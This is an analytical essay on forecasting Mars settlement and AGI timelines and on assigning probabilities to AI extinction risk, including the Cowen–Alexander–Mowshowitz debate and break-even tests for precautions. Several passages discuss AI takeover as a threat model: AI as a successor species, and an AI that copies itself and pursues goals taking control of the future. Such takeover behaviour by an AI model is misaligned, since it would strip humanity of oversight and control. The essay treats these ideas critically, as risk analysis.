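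Some of the remaining steps are also slow for reasons that better engineering can't remove. Good opportunities to fly to Mars occur roughly every 26 months. It would take at least two decades after the first births there to find out whether children born on Mars grow into healthy adults who can have children of their own. Even if rockets improved very quickly, we could not know by 2040 that a Mars settlement was able to sustain itself across generations.

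The dates that agencies and companies announce are usually for a landing or a first base, which is much easier to achieve than a settlement, and even these dates have often slipped. President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that Americans return to the Moon by 2020, and in 2019 the US government set a target of 2024. In 2017 Elon Musk said SpaceX aspired to land cargo on Mars in 2022 and send people in 2024. All four dates passed without the planned landings. New dates from the same organisations are therefore better treated as statements of intent. A forecast based on one should allow several more years for the landing and estimate separately the time from landing to settlement.

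### AI that can do most human work

Current forecasts for AGI range from next year to the next century, and the earliest are often the least precise. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"), points out that Benaich did not define AGI. When Benaich graded his ten predictions from the previous year, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Without a definition, it will be hard to grade "AGI 2027" in the same way.

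The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, defines several milestones for AI. Its "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a "superhuman AI researcher", a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The milestone closest to AI doing most human work is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

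For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. It defined AGI roughly as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at non-physical work.

The table also includes a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, as reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

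| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
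| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |

The panel's median year of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, so the median without that assumption would be later.

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because they define it differently. An AI could automate coding long before it could do a lawyer's job, and a test that includes robots will usually take longer to pass. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that one of Metaculus's definitions is too strict because it requires robotics, and too loose because an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

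They can't explain everything, however. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding a milestone as the panel's AGI, and the project's forecasters give it roughly even odds before 2028. Requiring the panel's agreement could add some delay, but hardly twenty years. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions.

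The 69-year gap between the last two rows is stranger. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as ability. But in both questions, Grace and her colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from thinking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other, and a date that shifts by decades with the wording is of little use to a planner.

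### How the AI forecasts have moved

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their median forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power also shifted toward earlier dates. These shifts are not fully independent, because everyone was watching the same AI systems improve.

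The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a new version of the group's model predicted the automated coder would arrive in 2031, about four years later than before. Observer reports that in February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario.

Then its forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR data on how long a task AI could complete. Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,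 admitted that it was unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

The largest change in forecasts came in November, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

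Others were also surprised. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

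How much one report should change a forecast depends on the strength of its evidence. METR's estimate had a wide range and covered only one company. METR saw nothing that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. One of their extrapolations, which gives a date of mid-2028, uses employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR considered informal staff polls of this kind very weak evidence.

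It would be reasonable to give 2027 and 2028 considerably more probability than a few months ago, while keeping a substantial chance of much later dates. In less than a year, the same group's central date for its main milestones has moved from 2027 to about 2031 and back to 2027. Revising a forecast as evidence comes in is good practice, but swings that large suggest that any narrow range given during that time was too narrow.

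Forecasters' recent errors are another reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters were much too slow and AI experts somewhat too slow, while company leaders were slightly too fast. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the result.

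Todd also found that most people had correctly predicted little effect on GDP and employment so far. He scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's and chose which ones to include, so this finding is less reliable than an independent evaluation. But it fits the distinction between what AI can do and how that affects the economy.

However, we can't simply extrapolate past changes in forecasts. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040 and expects to say 60% next year has a reason to say 60% now. If forecasters have reacted too slowly to evidence in the past, they should make the whole correction today. After that, the next surprise could move their forecasts in either direction.

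### When fast change widens a range, and when it moves it

Suppose a milestone is 40 years away at the present rate of progress, but the true rate might be 30% higher or lower. The milestone could arrive in 31 to 57 years. If progress becomes twice as fast and the rate is still uncertain by 30%, the range is 15 to 29 years, which is earlier and half as wide.

Fast change mainly makes us less certain about what the world will be like in a given year, and does not always make us less certain about when something will happen. If AI might start doing most human work in 2030 or in 2050, the range of possible economies in 2060 is very wide, because people could have had ten years to adapt or thirty.

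The date of a milestone is more uncertain when fast progress may end before the milestone arrives. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* explains why this may be true of AI. Much of the progress comes from companies buying more and more chips, and they can't keep increasing their purchases at this rate for more than a few years. AGI could come during this expansion or much later.

Suppose Ana gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2032, spread evenly over the six years, while Ben gives it 40%. Both think that if it hasn't arrived by then, it will have a 1% chance each year after that. Ana's median is the end of 2031 and Ben's is about 2051. Their medians are twenty years apart, although they differ by only 20 percentage points on whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2032. People with medians of 2030 and 2050 may therefore agree more than they seem to, so it is worth asking each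 of them for the probability of arrival within five years.

Fast change can also make a distant question immediate. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various tasks by 2027. Just over a year later, METR was measuring acceleration inside a company, and a threefold increase was the top of its range.

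If an automated coder is two years away, the poor record of 25-year forecasts is no longer the right comparison for predictions of when it will arrive. Forecasters can use short-range methods, state what would count as a miss, and see their mistakes soon enough to correct them. The coder's effects on wages, law and government in 2060 remain a long-range question. A self-sustaining settlement off Earth is itself still distant, because children would have to grow up there first, and cheaper rockets wouldn't shorten that time.

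## Putting a probability on an outcome without precedent

Nobody has a record of what happens after people build AI more capable than themselves. To estimate the probability of an outcome like this, a forecaster can use the base rate of something similar, divide the probability evenly among the possibilities, or make an argument and allow for the chance that it is wrong. She can also give a range, or refuse to give a number. People have tried all of these in the debate about whether AI will cause human extinction.

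### Choosing a reference class

Scott Alexander compares two reference classes for advanced AI in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his 2023 reply to Cowen. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed everyone, so the base rate for inventions is about 0%. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species arose from a less intelligent one and wiped it out, which makes the base rate for successor species about 100%. Users of LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, call trading competing reference classes in this way "reference class tennis".

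Neither record is as clear as it looks. If each major invention had carried a 3% risk of killing everyone, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would still be about 5%. We also could only have observed survival, because extinction would have left no one to observe it. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have coexisted for hundreds of thousands of years, and many people today carry Neanderthal DNA, so saying that earlier human species were "wiped out" oversimplifies what happened.

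Even with perfect records, each choice of reference class would need its own argument, and once people have made that argument, the base rate adds little. Someone who compares AI to past inventions has to argue that it will remain a tool in the ways that matter, so that people can notice when it goes wrong and switch it off. If they compare it to species instead, they have to argue that it will pursue its own goals and compete with us, even though companies are trying to build products that do what customers want.

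The same problem arises for a self-sustaining settlement off Earth. Polynesian voyagers settled most of the habitable islands they reached and fed themselves there. People have run bases in Antarctica for over a century, but all of them still depend on outside supplies. Antarctica is more like Mars than those islands are, because it offers settlers so little. But nobody has seriously tried to make the bases self-sufficient, so we can't learn much from them about how a determined attempt would go.

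Counting past harm doesn't avoid the choice either. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI, as analysts do with terrorist attacks. There have been too few of these deaths to establish a good trend, and any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But that trend would describe current AI, while people are worried about future AI.

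Calling a probability a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid the reference class problem either. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that subjectivist accounts of probability have their own version of it. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case.

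Reference classes are often more useful for one step than for the whole outcome. The history of large public programmes could help us estimate whether a government will fund a settlement for fifty years, though not whether children can grow up healthy there. We then have to combine the estimates for each step. Bates did this with conditional probabilities in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates argued that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

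But an expected-value calculation needs the average. If there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, the risk is probably low, yet the overall probability of catastrophe is 12.6%.

### Dividing the possibilities evenly

According to the principle of indifference, we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour one over another. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science Norton explains what is wrong with this using an example from Keynes. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book's cover. We have no more reason to think it is red than not red, so the probability of red is 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each have a probability of 1/2. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

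One possible fix is to divide the possibilities as finely as we can. When we toss two fair coins, for example, two of the four equally likely results have exactly one head. But we know those four are equally likely because we know how people toss coins. Colours have no finest division, and spreading probability evenly over wavelengths of light gives different answers from spreading it evenly over frequencies.

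Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose all we know is that AI able to do most human work is between 10 and 100 years away. If we spread the probability evenly over the years, the chance that it arrives within 20 years is 10/90, or 11%. We could just as well spread the probability evenly over the speed of progress, which must be between 1% and 10% of the total distance each year. Arriving within 20 years takes a speed of at least 5%, so the same information now gives a chance of 5/9, or 56%.

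Someone might also list a hundred ways that advanced AI could turn out, see that only one is extinction, and give it a 1% chance. Alexander points out that a more inventive person could get the estimate below 0.5% by adding more scenarios. But if we split "AI kills everyone" into ten different ways of dying, extinction makes up 10 of 109 scenarios and the estimate rises to 9%.

Alexander then relies on a similar count himself. He says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it a 50% probability. That does no harm with invented words, because we can't tell the statement from its denial. But if we treated real threats this way, we would give a 50% chance each to AI, nuclear war and a pandemic wiping out humanity. Those chances add up to 150%, which is impossible because humanity can be wiped out only once.

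Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% after thinking about it at length. He used the 50% rule to argue that anyone who gives a figure other than 50% must make a specific case for it. He is right, but 50% needs a case too, because anyone who understands the question knows something relevant and so is not totally ignorant.

Norton thinks it is reasonable to treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them, but that probabilities cannot always express this attitude. Under complete ignorance, "red" and "red or blue" would have the same support, but "red or blue" must have a higher probability than "red" unless blue is impossible.

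### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A person who has an argument for a very low or very high probability should ask how likely the argument is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that when experts calculate the risk of a catastrophe, the answer is only the risk if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

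P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

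A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Many such errors would not affect a paper's conclusion, and error rates vary by field, so these figures are only rough guides.

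"Probing the Improbable" suggests checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. If we are 99% confident in the theory, 90% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the arithmetic, the chance that all three are right is about 88%.

The correction matters most for extremely small numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there was a one-in-a-trillion chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster if it was. The overall risk would then be about 10⁻²⁴, which is tiny but 10¹⁶ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody should therefore have been as confident as the physicist's figure implies, although this doesn't show that the collider was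 dangerous.

A second, independent argument helps, because the conclusion is wrong only if both arguments fail. In this case, the second argument was that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces, and the Earth has survived.

The formula can also lower an estimate. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that implies a 90% chance that AI will cause extinction, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, she would put the risk at 5%. Her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 47.5%. Doubting an argument therefore tends to raise tiny estimates and lower extremely high ones.

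How far doubt about the argument moves an estimate depends on the fallback, meaning the risk if the argument is wrong. With a fallback of 80%, the same person's estimate would fall only from 90% to 85%. She can't get the fallback from the argument she doubts, so she has to find another argument or choose a reference class, which reopens the earlier disputes.

People who give a probability often don't make clear whether they have allowed for mistakes in their model of the world. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how this causes confusion. Some people report what their model implies, while others first allow for gaps and errors in it that they can't identify, which Ngo calls Knightian uncertainty. In his example, one person says that the risk from AI is 90%, and the other replies that nobody can forecast the future well enough to be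 so sure. Both get frustrated, and they never discuss why the first person sees so few ways to survive.

The first person is reporting P(X|A), and the second thinks she is reporting P(X). Ngo advises people to describe their models ("I see very few plausible paths to survival") or to say which kind of number they are giving. We can judge a model without knowing where it will fail, by how long someone has worked on it and how many of its predictions have come true. This makes it possible to estimate how much we are missing, though Ngo recognises that doing so may seem contradictory.

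### Giving a range instead of one number

Ngo suggests that people could divide an estimate into shares for "true", "false" and uncertainty they can't resolve. The 90% estimate of extinction, with its 50% chance of a flaw, would become 45% extinction, 5% survival and 50% unresolved. If we don't guess how likely extinction is when the estimate is flawed, its overall probability could be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

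An imprecise probability is a range that someone uses because no single number is justified. Mahtani gives the example of a person whose credence in a claim is the range from 0.1 to 0.4. She may just think that her evidence gives her no reason to pick 0.2 over 0.3, and she doesn't have to believe that one number in the range is the correct one.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. He considers a person who is offered two bets on an event, one after the other. The first bet wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, while the second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if her credence in the event runs from 10% to 80%, she can't tell whether either bet is good by itself, so she may turn both down.

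Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, replied that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Should you go with your best guess* also distinguishes a credence from the odds at which someone would bet. A person might have to choose odds that her evidence doesn't justify.

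A range can also be so wide that new evidence barely changes it. Vallinder discusses this problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* for people who include every credence compatible with their evidence. Suppose we get evidence that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A range of 10% to 40% moves to about 53% to 87%. But a range from nearly 0% to nearly 100% hardly moves, because a lower end of one in a billion rises only to one in a hundred million. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that many kinds of imprecise credence avoid the problem. Someone who gives a range should be able to explain why she excluded the numbers outside it.

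Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposed reporting ignorance separately. In his example, we have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. We know that at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the 1/6 our Belief in a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility. Someone who judged only by the visible sides would put the probability of a star at 1/3, which doesn't show that half the die is hidden.

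Lohn applied this to a study in which sceptics put the risk of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. He shows that both groups could in principle put the same weight, 0.05%, on the evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics would then put 49.95% on the evidence against it and 50% on ignorance, while the concerned group would put 0.15% on the evidence against it and 99.8% on ignorance.

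To reproduce the groups' probabilities, Lohn leaves ignorance out and divides the weight for catastrophe by the total weight for and against. A concerned group that considered itself almost entirely ignorant would therefore still say 25%. If we split the ignorance evenly instead, the concerned group's probability becomes about 50% and the other group's about 25%, so a 250-fold gap shrinks to a twofold one. Nobody asked either group for these weights, so the example doesn't show what they thought. But it is a good reason to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely they think the outcome is.

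### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, from a theory, or by asking people to trust her judgment.

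People who try to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI find no suitable past cases. They also find no theory like the one for asteroids, which lets scientists extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. They have to rely on judgment, and their judgments vary enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

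Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. We would need about a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart by Brier score. Someone who overestimates rare disasters could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many people do overestimate the risk of an AI disaster, because those who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting.

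Their objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that stops people from openly releasing AI models burdens them and should be able to explain why. "Forecasters said 3%" is not an adequate explanation if the forecasters can't give reasons that others can assess.

Hickman, who then worked at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that everyone makes forecasts about AI, including people who call the risk "negligible", and that numbers are clearer than words. But people can still interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only for giving a figure about a thousand times lower.

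Numbers do make it easier to catch mistakes, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. Someone puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She gives a cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in a hundred thousand, so the risk from the cyberattack alone is ten times her original estimate. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if she had said "extremely unlikely" and "very unlikely" instead.

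Hickman also points to Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. This shows that probabilities can be useful for an event with no obvious reference class. But the invasion came within months of these forecasts, after visible preparations for war, so the example is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are useful.

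The 1986 *Challenger* disaster is a closer comparison in one respect. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against the shuttle's launch had no large statistical trials either, and argues that people managing risks often have to work with imprecise and contested judgments. A government can't put off the choice until it has better probability estimates, because waiting means choosing to do nothing in the meantime.

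Low estimates of a rare event's probability are also hard to test. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million. If no track record could show that 1% is too high, none could confirm the lower estimate either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates.

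They also make a confident claim of their own, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied in the comments that uncertainty should make them doubt this too.

Another reader pointed out that a single probability of extinction depends on what people do about the danger, a problem that better forecasting would not fix. Someone might say 1% because she expects governments to regulate AI strictly. If a minister took her answer as a reason not to regulate, he would remove the condition that made it low. Policymakers should ask for at least two probabilities, one with a policy and one without it. Even these are hard to define for AI, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them.

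Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is a good reason not to defend a policy by citing a survey's median estimate. It is a weaker reason to ignore estimates altogether, because officials would still be judging the risk, only less openly. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. As the first reader pointed out, such policies should also work if the risk is high, because otherwise the government would in effect be betting that the risk is low.

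## Testing whether uncertainty weakens the case for preparing

Suppose a forecaster has done her best and still can't say whether the risk of a disaster is 0.1% or 10%. Cowen thinks people who are this uncertain about AI should go ahead with it, but Alexander thinks this conclusion doesn't follow. Much depends on whether they are unsure about the size of the danger or about whether a precaution would reduce it.

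### Cowen's case for going ahead

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen wrote that nearly all Americans alive today have only ever lived in relative physical safety and without radical technological change. He expected AI to bring such change, and thought the good would considerably outweigh the bad, though there would be a lot of bad.

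Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do beyond the short term. When printing began in Europe, no one knew where it would lead. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and it spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks people were still right to go ahead with printing and fire.

Cowen also distrusts long chains of reasoning that end in disaster. It is much easier to describe how AI could destroy civilization than how billions of people would adapt to it, so someone who reasons from scratch tends to become more pessimistic the longer she continues. This argument has some merit. In 1800 nobody could have explained how farmers would one day feed eight billion people, but that was not evidence that they would fail. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including the ones where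 AI kills everyone.

Agnosticism alone wouldn't favour going ahead, so Cowen adds that nobody can keep things as they are. He imagines being asked whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely, and replies that the long period of stability is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty whatever they decide. If they hold back, they will get the upheaval but may miss benefits such as cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks, and an AI industry led by the United States rather than China. He doesn't think international cooperation is realistic.

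Cowen supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has funded some of it, so he is not recommending that people do nothing.

Cowen's agnosticism conflicts with his optimism. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, he can't know that the good will outweigh the bad. He needs at least a rough forecast, and he takes it from the history of earlier technologies. History is a reasonable place to look, but he then has to explain why AI belongs in the same reference class as the printing press.

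His point about imagination is also weaker than it seems. He says disaster is easier to describe because "it is easier to destroy than create". If destruction is easier, we should expect more of it and also be suspicious of how readily we imagine it.

### What Alexander and Mowshowitz established

Alexander named the mistake he saw in Cowen's post the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* he imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they couldn't say what it would do. He also recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had studied the question, and the doctors treated the lack of studies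 as a reason to relax.

Alexander also complains that Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility" without giving a number. The phrase could mean 33% or 1%, and a reader needs to know which.

These examples show that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but they don't show that AI is dangerous. We would fear the starship partly because we would know that its builders could cross interstellar space and were probably far more powerful than we are. Nobody on Earth would be deciding whether to build it or giving anything up by refusing, so the example doesn't address Cowen's arguments about lost benefits and the lack of a stable alternative. Alexander hardly discusses either argument.

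Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, answered those arguments more directly. He agrees with Cowen about almost every earlier technology and agrees that stasis is not an option. But if everyone has to board some plane eventually, he would first work on making planes safer. He also accepts that racing China might be the less bad choice. For example, the risk of extinction might be 50% if America hurries and 75% if China builds the AI, though he doesn't endorse those figures. In that case, he says, people should admit they are accepting a 50% risk and not treat it as undefined and therefore almost zero.

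Mowshowitz also denies that his fears depend on a specific scenario. If people create something that is smarter and faster than they are, can copy itself and pursues goals, he expects it to take control of the future. He is right that a broad outcome can be likely even when every detailed story about it is unlikely. But he still needs to show that AI would take control, and he can't do that just by pointing out that his conclusion doesn't depend on the details.

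He adds that most possible arrangements of the world would be worthless to humans, so a true agnostic should be pessimistic. This argument has the same flaw as counting scenarios. Most arrangements of a tonne of aluminium can't fly, but aircraft engineers don't choose one at random. Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree about how much control AI developers have over what they get, and we can't settle that by assuming complete ignorance.

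People can also prepare for a danger without stopping the technology. Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* compared the AI debate to the Covid debate, in which some people wanted permanent lockdowns and others wanted to let the virus spread. He thought the best policy was to produce vaccines as fast as possible and rely on masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. For AI, he proposed a crash programme of alignment research. Cowen has funded alignment research himself, so he could support such a programme while opposing a pause.

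### A break-even test

To compare precautions, let *p* be the probability of a disaster and *L* the loss it would cause. The expected loss is *pL*. If a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the expected loss, it saves *prL*. It is worth its cost when *prL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

The break-even probability is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. A precaution that costs 1 and removes 10% of a loss of 1,000 breaks even when the probability of that loss is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%.

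Suppose the forecaster gives equal credence to risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

| Risk | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| Average of the three: 3.7% | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The precaution is worth taking, although it only breaks even on her middle estimate. If the risk is really 0.1%, she wastes 0.9 by taking it, but if the risk is 10%, she misses out on a net gain of 9 by doing nothing.

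Her uncertainty strengthens the case for preparing, compared with being sure of 1%, because her estimates differ by factors of ten. The high one is much further from the middle than the low one, so it pulls the average up. If she were torn between 0%, 1% and 2%, the average would be 1% and her uncertainty would make no difference. The average also depends on her credences. If she gave 90% to the lowest estimate in the table, 9% to the middle one and 1% to the highest, it would be about 0.28%, and the precaution wouldn't be worth taking. She still has to decide how much weight each estimate deserves, which is the problem of putting a probability on something unprecedented.

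The same risk can justify one precaution but not another. If the risk is 3.7%, a pause in AI development that cost 20 and halved the risk would not quite justify its cost, because it breaks even at a risk of 4%. A research programme that cost 0.1 and reduced the risk by 1% of its level would justify its cost, because it breaks even at a risk of 1%.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy. It asks whether governments with limited resources should halt progress, or divert effort, because of risks that nobody can quantify. Limited resources are a good reason to count the full cost of a precaution, including what else the money could have done, but they don't make the risk zero. The article also suggests that estimates of extinction from technology should start from zero, because that is the base rate. Taken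 literally, this would make learning impossible, because under the normal rules of probability no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

A better reason for suspicion comes from bgarfinkel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, who noticed that people who work on existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Suppose ten new threats each seem to have a 10% chance of being serious, and researchers settle the question for five of them. They will probably dismiss four or five of those, while the other five stay at 10%. The list of top worries will then consist mostly of unresolved threats. The 10% estimate could still be correct for each of them, but it would be worth checking how many threats that once seemed this worrying turned out to be serious when researchers could study them.

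### When a precaution might make things worse

So far the forecaster has known that the precaution helps. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it removes 0.6 × 10% − 0.4 × 10%, or 2% of the risk. The break-even probability rises to 1/(0.02 × 1,000), or 5%, which is above her average estimate of 3.7%, so the precaution is no longer worth its cost. It would need to be at least 64% likely to help. If it were equally likely to help or harm, no level of risk would justify it.

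Real precautions can easily have this problem. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safer, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead, as Cowen fears. Alignment research might make AI more controllable, but also more useful, which would attract investment and speed up AI development. An engine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

Philosophers call the general problem "cluelessness". In a 2000 article, James Lenman imagined a bandit two thousand years ago who spares a pregnant woman and could not have known that one of her distant descendants would be Hitler. Lenman argued that nearly all the consequences of our actions are hidden from us in this way, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that consequences alone make actions right or wrong.

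Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that we can often ignore the hidden effects. Helping someone across the road may change who is born centuries later, but so may not helping, and you have no more reason to expect a tyrant in one case than in the other. She thought the hard cases were those where we have specific reasons on both sides and can't weigh them against each other. For instance, saving children from malaria also affects population growth, and there are serious arguments both that this effect is good and that it is bad. Andreas Mogensen later argued that, on one plausible rule for such cases, an impartial donor might not be required to prefer an effective malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children.

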